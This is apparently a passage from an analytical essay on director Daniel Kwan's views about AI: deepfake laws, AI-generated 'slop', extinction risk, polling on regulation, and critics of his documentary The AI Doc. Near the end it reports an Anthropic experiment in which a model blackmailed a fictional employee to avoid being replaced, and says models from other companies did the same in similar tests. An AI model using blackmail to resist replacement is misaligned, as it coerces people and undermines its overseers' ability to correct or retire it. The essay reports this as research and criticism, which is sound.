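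Xue and colleagues found that people who were overconfident in their judgments were more willing to share videos they took to be real. The least accurate quarter of participants scored 45% but had expected 59%. The link between overconfidence and sharing is only a correlation, but it suggests that the people worst at spotting fakes may not be the most hesitant to share them.

### The laws that exist

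Several laws already covered deepfakes when Kwan and Gordon-Levitt complained of "no laws". Gordon-Levitt had heard that more laws govern making a sandwich than AI. President Trump had signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and it gave platforms until May 2026 to set up a system for removing them within 48 hours of a valid request. Most American states had their own laws against sexual deepfakes. Britain had made sharing them an offence in January 2024, and China had required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. The European Union's AI Act requires deepfakes to be disclosed, but when Kwan spoke this requirement was not due to apply until August 2026.

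Kwan also said he didn't believe anyone else would step in. But Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose classmate had made fake nude pictures of her, campaigned for the Take It Down Act, and the House of Representatives passed it by 409 votes to 2. Hollywood has led mainly on protecting performers' likenesses. The actors' union backed a California law, in force since January 2025, that restricts vague contract terms allowing a producer to replace a performer with a digital copy.

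Political deepfakes are much harder to regulate in the United States. California, the state in which Kwan places most hope, passed two laws in 2024 against deceptive election deepfakes, but a federal judge struck both down in August 2025, one on free-speech grounds. American law therefore protects people from fake pictures of their own bodies far better than it protects the public from fake events. Kwan's complaint is fair about fake events, which matter most for consensus truth. But the obstacle to regulating them is largely the First Amendment, which Hollywood's influence won't remove and which film-makers have good reasons to want to keep. Rules that require labels may have a better chance than bans.

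### The 2016 photographs

At the Sundance Film Festival later that month, Kwan told people to stop posting pictures of themselves from 2016 because, he said, companies were using them "to train their machines on you" and learn how people age, mxdwn reported. In Deadline's *Director Daniel Kwan On 2026 Photo Posting Trend* (2026), he added that tech companies were "running out of data on us".

The photographs would certainly be useful to AI companies. They normally pay people to label training images, but these already had dates, according to experts in CP24's *Viral ’2016′ social media trend a gold mine for AI firms* (2026). A picture from 2016 beside a new one also records ten years of real ageing, which could help software match an old photograph to recent surveillance footage. But none of the experts had evidence that a company started the trend or trained on the photographs, and the article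 says the trend may have begun innocently. Fortune (2019) had raised the same suspicion about an earlier craze for posting photographs taken ten years apart.

Kwan's suspicion is still reasonable, because a company could train AI on these posts without any plot. Weatherbed reported in *Meta fed its AI on almost everything you’ve posted publicly since 2007* that Meta had trained its AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and that users outside the European Union could not opt out. This also makes Kwan's advice less useful than it sounds, because Meta has probably had any photograph posted publicly in 2016 for years. Posting it again adds little beyond the date and perhaps a newer picture for comparison, though people who post previously private photographs give away more.

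### Fast food for the mind

Kwan's second worry would remain even if every generated video carried a label. He told Gordon-Levitt that generative AI doesn't have to compete with *Oppenheimer*, only to be good enough for the general public when it is free and easy to get. He makes the same point with his comparison to McDonald's, which he says he loves. Gordon-Levitt added that a company such as YouTube or Netflix can pay a person to make something or use software that attracts more views, and the software doesn't have to make great art to be the better deal.

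The comparison suggests a large but not complete loss for human work. About a third of American adults eat fast food on a given day, yet restaurants and home cooking have survived. But a much smaller change could put a film crew out of work. Viewers also may not recognize AI-made content as easily as diners recognize a McDonald's. Xue and colleagues cite research in which people valued content less when it was labeled as AI-made, while Ramos notes that people judging unlabeled documents often thought the AI-written ones were better. Labels could therefore protect some human work as well as shared truth, though they might not deter viewers who just want something free.

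Besides jobs, Kwan worries that slop will damage the "communal story" through which people understand one another. "We are what we eat," he said, and the last ten years had taught him that people are also what they see, read and hear. He wonders what a Hippocratic oath for storytellers would be. Gordon-Levitt agreed, but pointed out that Hollywood had turned storytelling into a commodity long before Silicon Valley did. If people are what they watch, the studios share responsibility for what people had become before generative AI arrived.

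He also thinks of imagination as a muscle that wastes away without exercise. The comparison is more convincing for people who make things than for people who watch them. Someone who lets software invent a story misses the practice of inventing it, but someone who watches slop instead of a bad sitcom may not be losing much. There is some evidence for his fear about the communal story. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found in 2024, in an experiment with about 300 writers, that ideas from AI improved individual short stories, especially those of the less creative writers, but made the stories more alike. However, this loss of variety across the group doesn't show that anyone's imagination had weakened.

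Kwan would like institutions to look after creative health the way governments promote physical fitness, and to develop ways of measuring it. He did not suggest how imagination could be measured.

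## Between doom and hype: catastrophic risk and public awareness, from March 2026

Kwan has been much less specific about extinction than many of the people in his documentary. In the interviews and talks consulted, the latest from March 2026, he gives no probability that AI will wipe out humanity and no date by which he expects AGI. Other people say the bleakest lines in the film. Tristan Harris, for instance, tells Roher about friends working on AI risk who think "their kids won't see high school", according to *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*. On the Center for Humane Technology podcast, Ted Tremper, rather than Kwan, mentioned human extinction while summarising the film.

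However, Kwan has signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that companies can develop it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". In October 2025, TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Calls to Stop AI Superintelligence Development* listed him among the signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from powerful technology, defines superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, which goes well beyond AGI.

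The preamble mentions possible human extinction, but also economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and threats to national security. Any of these could be a reason to sign. Gordon-Levitt, who also signed, talked mostly about companies seducing children and undermining democracy for money. Kwan's signature therefore shows that he thinks superintelligence is dangerous enough to prohibit for now, but not how likely he thinks extinction is.

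Three months later, Kwan told Gordon-Levitt that full bans never work on any technology. Taken literally, that contradicts the petition both men had signed. He most likely meant only the generative AI that people already use. If so, he is stricter about the most dangerous systems than he sounded in the January conversation.

### One worst case or a million

Harris and Raskin had wanted an AI counterpart to *The Day After*. Kwan told them on the podcast that nuclear war is easier to film because it has "one basic worst case scenario that you could depict", which viewers can see and agree they don't want. He said AI affects so many parts of life that "you could make a million movies".

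Kwan calls AI a hyper-object, the philosopher Timothy Morton's word for something too spread out in space and time for anyone to grasp as a whole. Harris explained the idea with the examples of a data centre on old farmland, a niece who can't find a job and a model that rewrites its own code. All three involve AI, but someone who encounters one may never connect it with the others.

This is a political problem as well as a problem for film-makers, because widespread worry about AI can hide a lot of disagreement about what to do. People who fear nuclear war mostly want the same outcome, even if they argue about how to get it. But someone who fears losing their job to AI may want a tax or a stronger union, and neither would stop an uncontrollable system. An international limit on training would do nothing about today's deepfakes.

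Kwan responded by looking for what the harms have in common. He wanted to explain why companies build AI the way they do, and so show audiences "not what to think, but how to think about AI", as he put it on the SXSW panel that No Film School reported on. This works well for harms that come from haste, but it helps less with criminal misuse, which may happen however carefully a company releases its model.

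The history of *The Day After* is also less encouraging than its admirers suggest. Harris links the film to the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to cut their nuclear arsenals. But William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University surveyed Americans before and after the broadcast and found hardly any change in opinion. The film's best-documented effect was on one viewer, President Reagan. The influence of a documentary about AI might likewise depend more on who watches it than on how many do, but Kwan said he wanted to reach as many people as possible.

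### Fear, hope and the company heads

*The AI Doc* follows Roher, an expectant father, as he learns how AI works and how it might kill everyone. His wife then tells him to find hope, and optimists describe cured diseases and an end to scarcity. Wang summarises the sequence as "this is bad", then "it's good", then "it's both", and says the producers went through the same stages. Roher finally takes his questions to the people in charge and, by Tremper's account, "gets no reassurances" from them. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed to interviews, Mark Zuckerberg declined, and Elon Musk accepted but never turned up.

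"Apocaloptimist" is the film's word for someone who takes both the dangers and the promise of AI seriously and acts on them. Kwan explained to Focus Features that the producers joined this odd word to a deliberately generic title. He also said that getting through this together means accepting very different views of how to deal with the technology.

Kwan bases his own middle position on what he learned making the film. He met people who build AI and people who are terrified of it, and found that they knew more than almost anyone but that "everyone still has their blind spots". He describes the experience as humbling and came out of it without answers. He hopes viewers will leave certain of only one thing, that "the default path we're on is not the one we want".

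That conclusion is modest, but it takes a side, because accelerationists, who want companies to develop AI as fast as possible, rather like the path we're on. And even if every expert has blind spots, the truth need not lie halfway between their views. When nobody can show that a much more capable system would be controllable, that uncertainty is a reason not to hurry. Harris makes the related point that a cancer drug doesn't prevent a bioweapon, which could leave a world unable to enjoy the drug. Kwan doesn't make this argument when he talks about humility, though his signature suggests that he accepts something like it.

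### Grief for an expected future

Kwan says he greeted each new member of the production with "a welcome and a sorry", because everyone who worked on it had to grieve. He means that people must say goodbye to the future they had expected, whether AI turns out to be the best technology in the world or the worst. He doesn't mean that "worst case scenarios are inevitable". At Sundance in January, he had similarly said that things were coming to an end and "that means something else is coming", according to Book and Film Globe.

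At SXSW he called the loss of that future "inevitable" while also asking people to break free of technological determinism. These statements are consistent if what people are losing is an expectation. A student who trained to be a translator may have to give up her plans even if AI goes very well for humanity, but she can admit this without accepting whatever the companies do next. It is riskier to talk about extinction in the language of grief, because people mourn what they can no longer save.

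One journalist who watched the film alone seems to have heard it that way. Wang remembers him repeating, "It's over, man." Kwan tried to assure him that this was a stage in the journey. Kwan urges people to see the film in a cinema, where they can laugh, cry and talk afterwards. Kim Witte and Mike Allen's 2000 review of research on frightening health messages gives some support for moving an audience from fear to action. It found that such messages work best when people also believe they can do something effective. A film about AI will have more trouble convincing viewers of that, because a person can stop smoking more easily than slow an arms race.

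### Narrow tools and Taiwan

When asked whether AI had ever astonished him in a good way, Kwan said that for now it makes the most sense in "very specific, narrow-use cases". Gordon-Levitt had used the same idea to argue for the superintelligence statement, asking why companies couldn't build one tool to help cure diseases and another for national security. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a good example of this kind of tool. It has been very useful to biologists, and people don't worry that it will resist being switched off. But general models are useful in science too, so using only narrow ones would mean giving up some benefits.

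Kwan's example was Audrey Tang's work in Taiwan. The best-known of the platforms, vTaiwan, used a program called Polis. Participants write short statements about an issue and vote on other people's, but they can't reply, which limits quarrels. The software groups people who vote alike and highlights statements that win support across the groups. In 2015 vTaiwan applied this to Uber, Kwan's favourite example of the default path. Supporters and opponents of the company agreed on matters such as insurance and licensing, and the government drew on that agreement in writing its rules.

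Kwan says that enough small agreements build the trust that people and lawmakers need to take on more polarising issues. Taiwan's recent politics don't support this very well. Its parliament has been bitterly divided since 2024, and in 2025 campaigners tried to recall dozens of opposition legislators at once. Polis also relies on fairly simple statistics and doesn't need a large language model, so it offers little evidence about whether the benefits of generative AI are worth the risks.

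### From polarisation to inaction

Kwan wants something like this consensus for AI itself. He told Den of Geek that "polarization leads to gridlock, gridlock leads to inaction", and that inaction benefits people who already have power. This is why he put people with opposing views in one film, and why he called the line between those who want to work together and those who don't "the only dividing line that matters".

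American politics partly supports the chain. Congress is deeply polarised, yet it passed the Take It Down Act almost unanimously because deepfake pornography had not become a party issue. In July 2025 both parties united in the Senate, voting 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, even though parts of the technology industry had lobbied for it. But both cases were fairly easy, since one concerned an obvious abuse and the other only required senators to reject a proposal. Writing rules for the strongest models would be harder because legislators would have to agree on who enforces them and how much progress to give up.

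Polls support Kwan's claim that people on the right and the left both want action. The Future of Life Institute published one alongside its 2025 statement. Futurism's *Steves Unite* reported that only 5% of respondents favoured fast, unregulated development, more than 73% wanted robust regulation, and about 64% thought nobody should build superintelligence until it was proven safe or controllable. In February 2026 the institute surveyed 1,004 likely voters for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which reports that they preferred human control with strong oversight to fast, lightly regulated AI by 80% to 10%, and that 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe.

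The institute campaigns for these policies, and the way it posed its questions favored them. In Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements, and few people will choose a statement against humans being in charge. Other pollsters found similar attitudes, however. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Pew Research Center found that year that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The parties differed more on trust, with 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats telling Pew they had at least some confidence in the United States to regulate AI effectively, presumably in part because a Republican was president.

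Prominent people have united in a similar way. The declaration's signatories include Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that the AI safety movement's new allies don't necessarily share its most extreme fears. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, supported only "the spirit" of the declaration's principles and added demands on collective bargaining, copyright and training. It also warned against conceding that AI adoption is inevitable, much as Kwan's critics had when he rejected a ban.

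So Kwan is right about the direction both sides want to move. But the polls don't measure how many voters would accept higher prices and slower medical progress for the sake of caution, or how many would change their vote over AI. The second number matters because politicians can safely ignore a large majority that cares more about something else.

### Too alarmed or too gentle

Critics mostly liked *The AI Doc*, and Rotten Tomatoes summarises their consensus as "a balanced inquiry". That balance has drawn objections from opposing sides.

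Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, thinks the film made fringe fears respectable. In Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, she objects to presenting Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, alongside Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone. She argues that viewers needed to know the interviewees' more extreme proposals, such as Yudkowsky's call for governments to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike and Connor Leahy's call for a 20-year pause. She also disputes several claims that Roher did not challenge, including the sandwich comparison that Gordon-Levitt had also heard, which leaves out the consumer, civil-rights and liability laws that already apply.

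She is right about the sandwich, but only partly right in her criticism of an Anthropic experiment in which a model blackmailed a fictional employee. The researchers constructed a scenario that left the model few other ways to avoid being replaced, and the film should have made that clear. But they didn't instruct it to blackmail anyone, and models from other companies also resorted to blackmail in similar tests. People within the field also fear extinction, including Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who appears in the film.

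Her most useful point concerns Harris, whom the film places between the pessimists and the accelerationists and whose call to action becomes its ending. His Center for Humane Technology received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people worried about existential risk. Harris introduced Kwan to the subject, and the institute organised the petition that Kwan signed and commissioned two of the polls that support Kwan's case for consensus. These ties don't make Harris's arguments wrong, but they make his position look less like a midpoint between the two sides.

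From the other side, TheWrap's *‘The AI Doc’ Review* (2026) complains that the film gives the company heads as much credence as their critics and hardly engages with their enormous financial stake in AI. The company heads promise a world in which nobody has to work, and the reviewer thinks the film asks too little about how people would pay for things if the economy stayed as it is. The reviewer compares the ending to a *South Park* moral in which both sides have problems and everyone must do their best. This seems the more damaging criticism for Kwan, because he himself says that the public shouldn't trust these companies and that their incentives are the central issue.

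In *Movie Review*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the risk of extinction very seriously, agrees that Roher "did not grill the CEOs" but defends the choice because Roher lacked the technical knowledge for a hostile interview and friendly questions kept his subjects earnest. Mowshowitz also thinks that giving the optimists a fair hearing showed how little they argued beyond saying that technology had been good before. He reports praise from both camps, including from Guillaume Verdon, a leading accelerationist. But a viewer has to be quite attentive to notice that an argument is missing when a charming speaker promises to cure cancer. Mowshowitz doesn't recall hearing the word "alignment", the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. If he is right, the film taught people to worry about losing control of AI without naming the main technical reason for that worry.

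Kwan doesn't answer any of these reviews by name in the interviews consulted. His closest reply is what he told Den of Geek before the film's general release. He said executives have no incentive to appear in a documentary without some control over the message, so the producers designed a film "even-handed enough" to include both the most afraid and the most excited. Some participants "bristled" at sharing it with their opponents. This explains why he invited everyone and is a decent answer to Weiss-Blatt's complaint about whom some experts had to appear alongside. It doesn't explain why the interviewers couldn't push harder once the guests had sat down. It even suggests that gentle questioning was one of the conditions for getting them to take part.

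### Who saw it

The film took about $1.3 million at the box office, or roughly 100,000 tickets at ordinary American prices. Harris had hoped for another *An Inconvenient Truth*, which took about $24 million in American cinemas in 2006. *The AI Doc* has also been available to watch at home, so its full audience is larger, but it was not the shared national event that *The Day After* was.

The evidence of the film's effect comes mostly from the people who made it. Kwan describes strangers starting to talk to each other as the credits rolled. At a screening for high-school students in Salt Lake City, a heavy ChatGPT user said the film had made him question how he used the chatbot. These stories are encouraging, but a survey of viewers before and after they saw the film would be stronger evidence.

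Large majorities already wanted strong rules in both of the surveys that the Future of Life Institute carried out before the film opened in March, so public ignorance may not have been the main obstacle. Harris's idea of "common knowledge" offers another explanation, that people may worry privately without realising that their neighbours do too, and can't act together until they know. Kwan noticed something similar in test audiences, who were glad to find they weren't alone. On this view, the film's purpose was to show people who were already worried how many others agreed with them, so a small cinema audience was a more serious disappointment than mixed reviews.
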